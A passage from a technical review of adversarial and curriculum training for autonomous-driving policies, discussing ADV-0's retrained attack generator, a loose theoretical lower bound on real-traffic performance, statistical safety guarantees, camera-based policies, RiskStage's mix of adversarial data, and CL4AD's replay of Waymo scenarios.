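The program simplifies the formula by drawing 32 candidates from the generator and then selecting one using only the exponential factor, so the prior affects which candidates appear but not the final choice. In the example, this raises the swerve's share at τ = 0.1 from 58% to 88%. The choice also depends on the scale of the returns. ADV-0 scores one point per metre of progress, and at τ = 0.1 a path that lowers the policy's return by one extra point is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely to be chosen. Unless the program rescales returns first, its best setting nearly always selects the candidate that gives the policy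 the lowest return, or one of several tied for lowest.

### Retraining the adversary

Running the policy against all 32 candidates would take too long, so ADV-0 estimates the returns from earlier drives. One round of training works as follows:

1. The generator, which starts as the DenseTNT traffic model, proposes 32 paths for one car in each of 32 recorded scenarios.
2. ADV-0 lays each path over the policy's last five drives through the same scenario. A drive scores one point per metre, plus 10 for arriving and minus 10 for crashing or leaving the road. The average over the five drives is the estimated return.
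3. It forms up to eight pairs of paths per scenario. The estimated returns in a pair must differ by more than 5 points, and the paths must be more than 2 metres apart.
4. It trains the generator with the same kind of preference loss as AlignADV, making the path with the lower return more probable. A frozen copy of the original traffic model serves as the reference and limits how far the generator drifts.
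5. The policy trains against attacks from the updated generator, and its new drives replace the oldest stored ones.

The adversary updates once for every five policy updates. The procedure doesn't check whether an attack is solvable, so the adversary can also learn to generate unavoidable crashes.

The stored drives cannot show how the policy would react to a new attack. To test the estimate based on them, ADV-0's developers simulated 12,800 runs against individual candidates. The estimate picked the worst of the 32 candidates 61% of the time. On average, the policy earned 29.9 points against the selected attacks and 27.6 against the worst ones, so the estimate is good enough to find serious attacks. About 21% of the selected attacks made the policy fail without a collision, compared with 8% when the developers selected for collisions alone.

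Retraining the attack generator made its attacks more dangerous. A policy trained on recorded traffic crashed in 40.7% of attacks from the retrained generators, compared with 36.3% of attacks from the original generator, when ADV-0 selected the attacks in the same way.

### A lower bound on performance in real traffic

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* includes a theorem that connects the return under attack to the return in real traffic:

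J(π, real) ≥ J(π, adversary) − [√2 × γ × V_max ÷ (1 − γ)] × √KL

V_max is the largest possible return, γ is the discount factor, and KL is the average divergence of the retrained generator from the original traffic model. The proof expresses the difference in return as a sum over time steps. At each step, changing the traffic can alter the expected value of the next state by at most 2 × V_max × TV, where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Summing the discounted steps divides this by 1 − γ, and Pinsker's inequality, TV ≤ √(KL/2), gives the final form.

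The proof rests on five assumptions, which are not equally plausible for traffic.

| Assumption | Plausibility |
|---|---|
| The original traffic model reproduces real traffic | Reasonable for common manoeuvres, doubtful for rare ones, which its training data barely contain |
| Other road users follow paths that do not depend on the ego vehicle's actions | False, since real drivers also brake and swerve |
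| The simulator moves cars as the real world would | Reasonable for ordinary driving, less so for emergency manoeuvres |
| Real driving starts from the same mix of scenes as training | False in a new city or on a new type of road |
| Rewards have an upper limit | True |

The first assumption also determines what the theorem covers. The developers intend the theorem to cover rare, dangerous events, but the proof sets real traffic equal to the original traffic model, which describes traffic as a whole. If a test consists only of the most dangerous 0.03% of that traffic, its total variation distance from the whole is 0.9997, out of a maximum of 1. Good average performance in traffic as a whole therefore guarantees almost nothing about performance on that test.

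Even for ordinary traffic, the bound is too loose to be informative. With γ = 0.99, the factor in square brackets is 140 × V_max. The developers report a "KL drift" of 0.27 after two million training steps. If this is the divergence in the formula, the penalty is about 73 × V_max, even though no return can be lower than −V_max. The divergence would have to be below about 0.0002 for the penalty to be smaller than the full range of possible returns. A companion theorem on safety costs has the same weakness.

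ADV-0 chooses the other car's path once per episode rather than at every step, which allows a much tighter bound. The two returns can differ by at most 2 × V_max × TV, which is no more than 0.73 × V_max for a divergence of 0.27. By the same reasoning, the crash rate in ordinary traffic could exceed the rate under attack by at most 37 percentage points. This guarantee is still weak, and it doesn't account for the selection among 32 candidates, which makes the training traffic more dangerous than the generator's own output.

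The theorem limits how much worse a policy can do in real traffic than it did under attack. The penalty is zero if the adversary behaves exactly like ordinary traffic, so the theorem gives no reason to expect adversarial training to work better than ordinary training. The case for adversarial training has to come from experiments.

### Tests against other adversaries

ADV-0 trained policies in MetaDrive on 400 recorded Waymo scenarios and tested them on 100 others, with attacks from four generators. It repeated this with six reinforcement learning algorithms and five seeds for each. The tables give averages over the six algorithms, and the spread is the average standard deviation between seeds. "Fixed generator" means ADV-0 without retraining. This table shows crash rates in per cent.

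| Trained on | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 20.9 ± 3.0 | 37.4 ± 3.8 | 36.8 ± 3.7 | 33.9 ± 4.0 | 31.0 ± 3.4 |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1 ± 1.8 | 33.1 ± 2.1 | 31.1 ± 2.0 | 31.2 ± 1.9 | 27.9 ± 1.6 |
| CAT | 18.3 ± 2.6 | 33.2 ± 4.3 | 31.3 ± 3.2 | 30.7 ± 2.5 | 26.1 ± 3.4 |
| ADV-0, fixed generator | 16.7 ± 2.4 | 31.7 ± 3.0 | 29.9 ± 3.5 | 27.0 ± 2.8 | 23.9 ± 4.1 |
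| ADV-0 | 15.9 ± 1.9 | 28.9 ± 2.9 | 27.1 ± 2.5 | 26.3 ± 2.5 | 21.7 ± 2.1 |

The next one shows how much of their routes the same policies completed, also in per cent.

| Trained on | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 69.2 ± 3.5 | 62.2 ± 3.8 | 64.2 ± 4.0 | 62.5 ± 4.0 | 63.8 ± 3.1 |
| Rule-based attacks | 68.2 ± 3.2 | 63.7 ± 4.7 | 65.0 ± 2.1 | 64.2 ± 4.2 | 64.1 ± 3.0 |
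| CAT | 72.0 ± 1.4 | 66.0 ± 1.8 | 66.7 ± 1.7 | 66.0 ± 2.1 | 67.6 ± 2.1 |
| ADV-0, fixed generator | 71.9 ± 2.0 | 66.4 ± 1.8 | 67.7 ± 1.7 | 67.2 ± 2.4 | 67.9 ± 2.2 |
| ADV-0 | 74.2 ± 1.1 | 69.5 ± 1.1 | 70.4 ± 1.1 | 69.9 ± 1.3 | 71.0 ± 1.6 |

ADV-0 did best in every test, and its advantage carried over to unfamiliar attacks. Compared with the replay baseline, it reduced crashes by 8.5 points under its own attacks and by 7.6 to 9.7 points under the others. Under CAT's attacks, its crash rate was 4.2 points lower than that of the policy trained on them. Each figure comes from 30 training runs, and this difference is several times its standard error. The result is stronger evidence of transfer between generators than the SAGE experiment provides, but in both experiments the test attacks are similar in kind to the training attacks.

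The benefit of retraining the adversary varies more between algorithms. Under ADV-0's attacks, retraining lowered the crash rate by 2.8 percentage points on average, but by 10 points for TD3 and only 1.3 on average for the other five. Retraining also takes longer, with a million steps taking 5.9 hours for ADV-0 and 4.0 for CAT, so the comparison matches the methods on training steps but not on computing time.

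Another experiment with TD3 compared ADV-0's continuously retrained generator with one that was trained against the initial policy and then frozen. Both had the same training budget. The policy trained with the frozen generator crashed in 37.8% of episodes on average over the five tests, compared with 25.5% for ADV-0 and 34.4% for the replay baseline. Training against an adversary specialised for an outdated policy was therefore worse than training without one, at least for TD3, the algorithm that benefited most from retraining.

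All the adversarial training methods in this comparison used the same schedule for how often and how intensely attacks occurred, so the schedule cannot explain ADV-0's lead. The results show that an adaptive adversary helps when added to a schedule. They don't show whether it could replace one, because no version of ADV-0 was trained without the schedule.

ADV-0 also fine-tuned two planners that had learned by imitating recorded drivers. Average crash rates over the five tests fell from 35.7% to 26.3% for PlanTF and from 39.6% to 30.5% for SMART. Neither planner was fine-tuned on recorded traffic alone for comparison, so some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning rather than from the attacks.

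### Tests on rare events in real recordings

For a test without generated danger, ADV-0's developers searched 500 other Waymo scenes for four kinds of rare event:

- a time to collision below 0.4 seconds (7.4% of scenes);
- two road users crossing the same point less than a second apart (3.4%);
- very hard braking or abrupt changes in acceleration (3.2%);
- unusual patterns of movement (5.2%).

The percentages correspond to 37, 17, 16 and 26 scenes. The policies drove through these scenes while the other cars either reacted to them or replayed their recorded paths. The table averages the four categories. "Hard braking needed" is the share of time in which avoiding a collision would require braking at more than 6 m/s².

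| Trained on | Other cars | Near misses | Hard braking needed | Average minimum time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | React | 89.5 ± 4.3% | 69.7 ± 5.3% | 0.59 ± 0.19 s |
| Recorded traffic only | Replay | 85.1 ± 4.6% | 68.5 ± 4.7% | 0.98 ± 0.46 s |
| Rule-based attacks | React | 74.5 ± 6.0% | 48.8 ± 3.7% | 0.86 ± 0.20 s |
| Rule-based attacks | Replay | 68.8 ± 9.1% | 52.1 ± 1.8% | 1.60 ± 0.54 s |
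| CAT | React | 83.0 ± 6.0% | 44.8 ± 6.1% | 0.83 ± 0.19 s |
| CAT | Replay | 75.4 ± 7.9% | 51.2 ± 4.7% | 1.42 ± 0.46 s |
| ADV-0 | React | 63.5 ± 4.3% | 33.7 ± 3.8% | 0.99 ± 0.19 s |
| ADV-0 | Replay | 61.0 ± 3.9% | 36.5 ± 2.9% | 1.53 ± 0.18 s |

In scenes that no generator had altered, the policy trained with ADV-0 spent about half as much time needing to brake hard as the replay baseline, and it drove more smoothly. This suggests that training on generated attacks transfers to real traffic.

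However, the developers report neither collisions nor route completion for these scenes. Their definition of a near miss excludes collisions, so a policy could improve its score by crashing instead of narrowly escaping. It could also keep a longer time to collision by driving very slowly. Stoler and colleagues counted collisions in hard real scenes and found that CAT brought no improvement, even though CAT beats the replay baseline on every measure in this table. It is therefore still unknown whether ADV-0 prevents crashes in real dangerous scenes.

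### Guarantees from repeated runs

A guarantee can also come from running a finished policy many times and counting its failures. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, calculate a limit on the probability that a new run breaks a safety rule, and generate training scenarios to improve it. If k of N runs broke the rule, the limit is

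ε = (1/N) × [k + d − 1 + √(2 × (k + d − 1) × ln(1/δ))]

Here d is the number of adjustable parameters in the boundary the method draws between safe and unsafe states. There is a chance of at most δ that the sample of runs was misleading and the limit is wrong, which is why safety is guaranteed only "probably approximately". With the paper's values of N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, confidence is 99.9%. For example, if 50 runs fail and d is 10, the observed failure rate is 5% and the limit ε is 8.8%.

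The guarantee holds for one policy, on new runs from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Prashant and Easwaran assume that training and deployment produce the same distribution of runs, and they call this assumption trivial. For driving, it is the hardest assumption to satisfy, and it excludes new kinds of danger.

The method first trains a policy normally, then runs it to collect safe and unsafe examples. A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each observation into a short list of numbers and can reconstruct it from them, maps similar states close together. The method draws a strict and a lenient boundary around the safe region of this map. The safety of states between the two boundaries is uncertain, so the method generates more states near them, finds starting positions that lead there, and continues training from those positions. The curriculum is therefore based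 on uncertainty about safety rather than on a scale of danger.

The experiments used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and CartPole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. The table shows lower and upper bounds on the probability of breaking the safety rule, and the average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The methods in the last four rows generate training tasks or disturbances.

| Second phase of training | Ant: limits | Ant: reward | CartPole: limits | CartPole: reward |
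|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11–41% | 0.62 | 21–48% | 0.80 |
| Standard PPO | 20–45% | 0.81 | 21–43% | 0.91 |
| CoDE | 8–29% | 0.93 | 15–29% | 0.97 |
| Genetic curriculum | 14–45% | 0.90 | 6–24% | 0.93 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 9–24% | 0.96 | 10–19% | 0.95 |
| Generated uncertain states | 9–18% | 0.94 | 10–15% | 0.96 |

Training on uncertain states gave the lowest upper limits, with little or no loss of reward. Its advantage over curriculum adversarial training is modest, and Prashant and Easwaran report averages over several seeds without showing how much the results varied between them. An upper limit of 15% or 18% would also be far too high for a car.

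More runs could lower the limit. The accident rate estimated earlier from Waymo's figure is one crash in 1.4 million scenarios. To show with 99.9% confidence that its crashes are rarer than that, a policy would have to complete about 9.7 million scenarios without a crash. At GPUDrive's speed of a million steps per second, simulating that many nine-second scenarios would take roughly 15 minutes. Making the simulated scenarios representative of real roads is the difficult part.

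Any change to the policy also invalidates its guarantee. A related method for robots, in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026), tests a policy on a stated distribution of scenarios, adds any failures to the training set, retrains the policy, and starts the test again from scratch.

### Why the game can fail to settle

Two players that keep adapting to each other may never converge. Suppose the policy chooses a number x, the adversary chooses y, and the policy's return is x × y. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players adjust simultaneously with a small step size η, each in the direction that currently helps it most, their distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of √(1 + η²) per step. If they take turns, they circle the equilibrium indefinitely. In driving, a policy might learn to handle cut-ins from the left,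 lose that skill when the adversary switches to the right, and have to relearn it when the adversary switches back.

More realistic games can behave in the same way. *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) gives a condition under which learning converges. In a case that violates it, learning keeps oscillating even though the game has only one equilibrium. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026) also alternates between training a driving policy for left turns across traffic and training an adversary, so that the policy does not overfit to fixed attacks.

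Keeping the adversary close to ordinary traffic should make the game more stable. In the example, adding a small penalty on y² to the adversary's objective turns the circles into an inward spiral. The ADV-0 paper proves that an idealised version of its game converges to a unique equilibrium. The proof assumes that each player solves its problem exactly and that the policy's own objective includes the KL penalty, but neither is true of the real program. None of the five ADV-0 runs extended to two million steps collapsed, and results varied about as much between runs as with CAT. This is encouraging, although a policy can forget how to handle old attacks without collapsing.

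### Whether training on attacks harms ordinary driving

In image recognition, training a network on attacks can make it worse at its ordinary task. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause mistakes. On the CIFAR-10 image collection, adversarial training raised accuracy on altered images from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered accuracy on normal images from 95.2% to 87.3%.

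Both networks classified every normal training image correctly, so the lost accuracy was due to worse generalisation. Raghunathan and colleagues reproduced this loss in a simple mathematical problem where one solution is best for both normal and altered data, and where training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. With few examples, fitting the altered data required a complicated function that generalised badly. The disadvantage shrank with more data, both in this problem and on CIFAR-10. On handwritten digits, adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy. According to *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022), adversarial training with too few examples can even make a network worse at handling the attacks.

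ADV-0's tests show no such loss in driving policies, although these were trained on only a few hundred recordings. In recorded traffic, ADV-0 lowered the crash rate from 20.9% to 15.9% and raised route completion from 69.2% to 74.2%. CAT also improved both figures, while rule-based attacks lowered route completion by about one percentage point. The fine-tuned planners also crashed slightly less in recorded traffic, but they kept less closely to their target speed.

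The difference is likely because the image classifier was already very good at its ordinary task, whereas the replay baseline crashed in a fifth of ordinary scenarios. Training on generated attacks gave the driving policy practice in basic skills, such as braking in time, that it also needed in normal traffic. A policy that hardly ever crashes has less to gain from this practice and may be more likely to get worse at ordinary driving, but these experiments did not include one.

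## Policies that drive from camera images

Most of the experiments so far compute the policy's observation from the simulator's record of where every car is. A real car has to work this out from its sensors, and cameras are usually the most important of them. Researchers avoid training from images mainly because reinforcement learning can take billions of steps, and rendering a realistic picture at every step is slow.

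The simulator's record also includes road users that no camera could see. Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pictura*, trained one policy on simple flat-coloured camera views and another on exact positions and speeds. They deleted single road users from a scene and measured how much each policy's probability of braking changed. Deleting a completely hidden road user had no effect on the camera policy but changed the other policy's probability of braking. The camera policy also slowed at blind corners whether or not a car was coming, while the other policy accelerated when the hidden road was empty.

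Whether a policy receives exact positions or camera images affects which dangers it can learn from. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van. A policy with exact positions can brake before the pedestrian comes into view, so it may pass the scenario easily. A camera policy can pass only by slowing down for any van that might hide someone. The two policies can have very different success rates on the same scenario, so a risk scale tuned on exact positions may be wrong for camera policies.

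### A teacher that edits traffic scenes

An early automatic curriculum in the CARLA simulator still trained its policy on a bird's-eye map drawn from exact positions instead of camera images. In *Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Driving*, Brunnbauer, Berducci and colleagues (2024) described junctions in Scenic, a language in which the experimenter states what may vary and a program fills in the details. The settings that could vary were the ego vehicle's route, the number of other cars, their speed and whether they obeyed traffic lights. A generator searched for settings with high estimated regret, and past scenarios were stored for replay. Early in training, the generator moved towards straight routes and fewer cars. On 12 held-out scenarios, the method performed about as well as uniform sampling at first and declined less later.

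In *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) gave the policy a 256 × 256 pixel colour image and the ego vehicle's speed, turning rate and acceleration. They represented each scenario as a graph whose nodes are evenly spaced points along the road. Each node is empty or holds the ego vehicle, another road user or an obstacle such as a parked car. The edges record which points follow or lie beside one another, and where each vehicle is going. Because every node is on the road, the teacher cannot place a car inside a building.

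Training works as follows:

1. The teacher half fills a store of 1,000 places with random scenarios. For each one it picks a junction, a route for the ego vehicle, and the other road users with their positions, destinations and speeds.
2. In 20% of rounds, it creates another random scenario and scores its learning potential.
3. In the other 80%, it draws 32 scenarios from the store and the policy trains on them. The draw gives 70% of the weight to learning potential and 30% to how long ago a scenario last came up.
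4. After training, the teacher makes two random edits to each of these scenarios. It may change the ego vehicle's destination, alter another road user's type or speed, or add or remove a road user.
5. A new or edited scenario enters the store only if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring one already there.

This is close to ACCEL, except that it starts from random scenarios rather than very simple ones. The learning potential is the score from Prioritized Level Replay, modified to count only outcomes better than the value function predicted.

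A simplified case shows how the score removes scenarios. Suppose a run earns 1 for success and 0 for failure, the policy succeeds with probability p, and the value function predicts a return of V at the start. A success beats the prediction by 1 − V and a failure adds nothing, so the average score is

p × (1 − V)

If the prediction is accurate, V equals p and the score is the learnability, p(1 − p). A scenario that the policy never passes has p = 0 and scores zero whatever the prediction. A mastered scenario, which the policy always passes, scores zero only if V is 1. If V is 0.5 instead, the score is 0.5, twice the highest possible learnability. Such errors are likely with camera images, because a junction with a hidden car can look the same as an empty one. This may partly explain why replay methods mostly stored mastered levels in Rutherford and colleagues' tests.

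In the driving experiment, the selected scenarios included more road users as training went on, eventually more than under uniform sampling. Abouelazm and colleagues then tested the policies at junctions not used in training, with random traffic at three densities. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Traffic density, share of maximum | Fixed training scenarios | Uniform sampling | Graph-based curriculum |
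|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 71 | 80 |
| 75% | 31 | 55 | 68 |
| 100% | 16 | 35 | 56 |

The paper reports gains over uniform sampling of 9 percentage points in light traffic and 21 in dense traffic, which are relative increases of 13% and 60%. All the remaining failures were collisions, so the best policy still crashed in 44% of dense scenarios, at an average speed of about 8 km/h.

The test junctions were new, but the types of road user and their behaviour were familiar from training. The curriculum had also moved towards busier traffic by the end of training, so its larger lead in dense traffic may come partly from practice in those conditions rather than from the order of training.

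Much of the curriculum's benefit was faster learning. In dense traffic, the curriculum policy succeeded 50% of the time after a million updates, compared with 12% for uniform sampling. After two million updates, the rates were 56% and 35%, so uniform sampling was catching up. Its success rate also fell from 12% to 4% and then rose to 29% within half a million updates, so the size of the final gap depends partly on when training stopped. The comparison doesn't report how much results varied between training runs. Both methods used the same number of training steps, but the curriculum also needed extra simulation to score new and edited scenarios.

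### A teacher that drives the other cars

The graph-based teacher decides where the other cars start and where they are going, but it does not control how they respond to the ego vehicle along the way. A second method from the same group does this. Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving*, trained a teacher by reinforcement learning to drive all the surrounding cars at a chosen difficulty λ, from 1 (easiest) to −1 (hardest). The reward for each of these cars is

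(1 − K) × (1 − |λ|) × (its own driving reward) + K × λ × (the ego vehicle's driving reward)

Here K = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance to the ego vehicle and σ is 5. The magnitudes of λ and 1 − |λ| are both at least 0.1. At λ = 1, nearby cars get more reward when the ego vehicle does well, so they learn to make way for it. When λ is near zero, they mostly pursue their own goals, and at −1 they learn to obstruct it. If distances are in metres, K is 0.61 at five metres and 0.01 at fifteen, so distant cars focus on their own driving.

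The teacher and the policy take turns training. The policy works through nine difficulty levels, moving to a harder one when it succeeds in more than 75% of episodes and to an easier one when it succeeds in fewer than 25%. It also revisits easier levels with a probability of 30%, to limit forgetting. The policy receives a front camera image, a grid of laser distance measurements (LiDAR) and the car's own motion, while the teacher receives the exact state of everything.

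The comparison policy trained in CARLA's standard rule-based traffic. Both policies drove through three junctions not used in training. All figures except speed are percentages of episodes.

| Test traffic | Trained with | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Curriculum | 72 | 21 | 0 | 2.2 m/s |
| Rule-based | Rule-based traffic | 76 | 3 | 18 | 1.4 m/s |
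| Teacher, easiest | Curriculum | 65 | 31 | 4 | 1.8 m/s |
| Teacher, easiest | Rule-based traffic | 43 | 38 | 18 | 0.8 m/s |
| Teacher, middle | Curriculum | 45 | 53 | 0 | 1.7 m/s |
| Teacher, middle | Rule-based traffic | 47 | 53 | 0 | 0.9 m/s |
| Teacher, hardest | Curriculum | 40 | 58 | 0 | 1.6 m/s |
| Teacher, hardest | Rule-based traffic | 41 | 59 | 0 | 0.8 m/s |

In rule-based traffic, the curriculum policy had 18 points more collisions than the comparison policy and 18 points fewer timeouts. Abouelazm and colleagues conclude that the curriculum led to safer driving in this traffic, which the collision figures contradict. They reasonably point out that the comparison policy waits for every other car to leave the junction. The curriculum policy does not wait.

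In the hardest traffic, the policy trained with this teacher succeeded about as often as the one trained without it. The curriculum policy may have had little practice at the hard levels. It succeeded in 65% of the easiest test episodes, below the 75% it needs to move up a level. If it did no better at the training junctions, it would have stopped moving up, much as the adaptive rule did in the video game Boulderdash. The difficulty setting also has little effect at the hard end, where the policy's success rate was 39% at λ = −0.5 and 40% at λ = −1.

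### How much danger to mix in

An end-to-end model turns camera images directly into a planned path. Such models usually learn by imitating recorded driving, so training them on dangerous situations requires realistic images of those situations and a good path to imitate. *RiskStage* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) produces both from nuScenes recordings. Its system reconstructs a recorded scene in three dimensions, inserts another car and searches for a path on which that car would hit the ego vehicle if the ego vehicle drove as recorded.

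The system keeps an attack only if it finds a way for the ego vehicle to escape by braking, accelerating or moving sideways without leaving the road or hitting anyone else. A planning program then picks a safe path for the model to imitate. In an ablation, the search found no escape for 15% of conflicts when it was guided by the attacking car alone, and for 1% when it also accounted for the road and the surrounding traffic.

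Xie and colleagues fine-tuned three pretrained models with five different shares of adversarial data. Each run used the same number of training samples and kept its share constant throughout, so the experiment tests the effect of the proportion of dangerous data but does not test the effect of order. The actual proportions are also lower than their labels. Only 549 of the 700 training scenes have an adversarial version, and the original scene replaces the missing ones, so about 78% of scenes contain an attack in the runs labelled "100%".

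The first two tests in the table are open-loop. They check whether the model's planned path would hit anything in the next three seconds, and a lower score is better. The third test is closed-loop and runs in a simulator built from ten reconstructed nuScenes scenes. Its score is route completion multiplied by a measure of safe and comfortable driving, and a higher score is better.

| Test | Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
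|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial scenes, collisions (%) | UniAD | 19.3 | 17.6 | 18.1 | 17.0 | 16.9 |
| | VAD | 21.4 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 19.5 |
| | DiffusionDrive | 19.1 | 17.9 | 17.8 | 17.2 | 16.7 |
| Original scenes, collisions (%) | UniAD | 2.21 | 2.17 | 2.25 | 2.09 | 2.15 |
| | VAD | 2.05 | 1.97 | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.76 |
| | DiffusionDrive | 1.72 | 1.39 | 1.52 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Closed-loop score | UniAD | 0.331 | 0.413 | 0.377 | 0.238 | 0.304 |
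| | VAD | 0.185 | 0.221 | 0.245 | 0.220 | 0.214 |
| | DiffusionDrive | 0.297 | 0.306 | 0.348 | 0.295 | 0.295 |

On adversarial scenes, all three models did best with 100% adversarial data. The gains were modest, about two percentage points. The first 25% of adversarial data brought almost two thirds of the average improvement. Collisions on the original scenes also fell slightly.

In closed-loop driving, UniAD did best at 25% and the other two models at 50%. At 100%, the three models' average score was the same as with no adversarial data, possibly because a model that has mostly practised evasion also evades when there is no need. UniAD's comfort score, which penalises abrupt movements, fell from 0.81 with no adversarial data to 0.51 at 100%, but the other two models' comfort scores hardly changed.

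The closed-loop result is weak evidence for an exact mix. Each figure comes from one training run and ten scenes, so a complete change of outcome in one scene can move the score by 0.1. Fine-tuning on re-rendered ordinary scenes alone changed the scores by 0.02 to 0.04. A higher score also does not always mean fewer crashes. VAD's score rose at 50% because it stayed on the road more and completed more of its route, while its collision measure got slightly worse.

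Still, the direction of the result agrees with the VILTA experiment, where policies handled hazardous scenes better when those scenes made up a smaller share of their training. SAGE and AlignADV both raise the frequency of attacks to 90% of episodes, but neither has shown that so high a share is better than a moderate one. Their policies learn by trial and error, so the best share for them could differ.

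Xie and colleagues also tested the models on attacks from two other generators, Challenger and SafeMVDrive. Averaged over the three models, training on 100% adversarial data cut collisions by about 11% on attacks from the generator used in training and by 6% to 7% on attacks from the other two. Some of the benefit carried over, but a good part of it was specific to the training generator. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a similar pattern across planners, with each planner improving most on scenes generated against itself.

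### From rendered images to real roads

Even in realistic images, attacking cars can be recognizable by their appearance. RiskStage takes its attacking cars from a library of ten vehicle models, then adjusts their lighting to match the scene. If they still look slightly different from recorded cars, a policy could learn to avoid cars with that look. It would then do well against new attacks from the same system but gain nothing on a real road. The tests on Challenger and SafeMVDrive partly check for this, because those systems render their scenes differently. The gains there are smaller, which is consistent with some learning of this kind. A training set in which some of the inserted cars drive harmlessly would be a more direct check.

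Adapting the danger to the policy also takes longer with images. RiskStage needs 112 seconds per valid scenario on one graphics card, so 10,000 attacks would take 13 days. CAT, which works only with positions, needs about three seconds. For now, camera-based training therefore mostly has to use attacks prepared in advance, which were less effective than adapted ones in CAT's experiments.

One way around this problem is to learn to drive from crude images and switch to realistic ones afterwards. In *ARGUS*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on flat-coloured camera views like those in *Pictura*. They then froze the part of the network that makes driving decisions and trained a new image-reading part, so that a realistic picture would produce the same internal description as a crude drawing of the same scene. This took only 25 hours of reconstructed camera footage. On a benchmark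 made from reconstructed real drives, the policy kept 95% of its score after the switch. A policy that had learned from exact positions kept only 66%, even though it had scored slightly higher before. The skills taught by the driving curricula in earlier sections may likewise depend on information that is lost when the policy has to use cameras.

ARGUS also succeeded in 72.9% of the scenes in a safety-critical benchmark, compared with 61.8% for the best planner trained by imitation. During its training, copies of the same policy drove all the road users for about 60 billion steps, and danger arose from their mistakes rather than from a purpose-built adversary. Nobody has compared this approach with a curriculum of generated attacks using the same amount of compute.

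All of these image tests use rendered scenes. Yin and colleagues leave testing on a real car's cameras to future work. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers nearly a hundred studies in CARLA and finds that most of the policies have never driven outside the simulator. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a CARLA benchmark of unfamiliar situations, explicitly makes no claim that its results carry over to real roads.

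Better images would close only part of the gap between simulation and reality. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) separates a perception gap, in what the car sees, from an actuation gap, in how it moves. Image generators can narrow the perception gap, though they still produce visual errors, but they don't affect the actuation gap. *Sim2Real-AD* (2026) explains that the same command moves a real car differently from a simulated one because of its steering, its tyres and the delay before its controls respond. At 8 km/h, the speed in the CARLA junction experiments, a car travels less than half a metre during a delay of 0.2 seconds. At 72 km/h, the speed in the original cut-in example, it travels four metres, which is most of the gap between the cars in the severe version.

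## Curricula over 80,000 recorded scenarios: CL4AD

CurricuVLM and AlignADV each trained a policy for about a million steps, so badly chosen scenarios took up a noticeable share of the training steps. Batched simulators, which run hundreds of scenarios at once, can supply billions of steps, and uniform sampling might then eventually teach a policy everything a curriculum could. Koprulu and colleagues tested this with CL4AD (curriculum learning for autonomous driving), which chooses among as many as 80,000 recorded Waymo scenarios. Because these scenarios were not generated to be dangerous, the experiment tests adaptive selection rather than rising risk.

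### Self-play in a batched simulator

In most of the earlier experiments, one car learned while the others replayed recordings or followed an adversary's path. In self-play, the same policy controls every car. Each car has its own observation and goal, so a scenario with 20 cars provides 20 streams of experience.

CL4AD runs in GPUDrive, which simulates many scenarios in parallel on one graphics processor. GPUDrive reduces computation by checking for collisions only between nearby objects and by describing roads with 10 to 15 times fewer points than the original maps. The first policies that Kazemkhani and colleagues trained in GPUDrive reached 95% of their goals across 1,000 scenarios after 15 hours.

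In the main CL4AD experiments, 800 scenarios run at once, each with up to 64 controlled cars. A car receives a reward of 1 for coming within 2 metres of the recorded driver's final position and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. The episode continues after a crash. The policy updates after every 524,288 steps, where one step is one car acting once.

A run of 2 billion steps takes about 60 hours, or roughly 9,000 steps per second. GPUDrive alone can simulate over a million steps per second, but in training the network must also choose every action and learn from the results. Training can therefore be slow even when simulation is fast, so a curriculum could still help.

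Uniform sampling is a strong baseline here. Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, trained a policy on 10,000 Waymo scenarios for a day on one graphics processor. On 10,000 unseen scenarios, 99.81% of cars reached their goals, 0.44% collided and 0.31% left the road. Excluding the many cars that started next to their goals, 99.4% reached them, 0.5% collided and 0.6% left the road.

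### How CL4AD stores and replays scenarios

CL4AD adapts Prioritized Level Replay, the method from the game experiments that scores levels and returns to the useful ones. It selects a new batch of scenarios every 2 million steps:

1. With probability one half, it draws the batch at random from scenarios that the policy has not yet met. Otherwise, or once none are left, it replays scenarios from its store.
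2. The policy drives all the cars in each scenario. When the last car has finished, CL4AD calculates a score for the episode.
3. It averages the scores from all episodes of the scenario since the last selection, and uses the average to update the scenario's rank.

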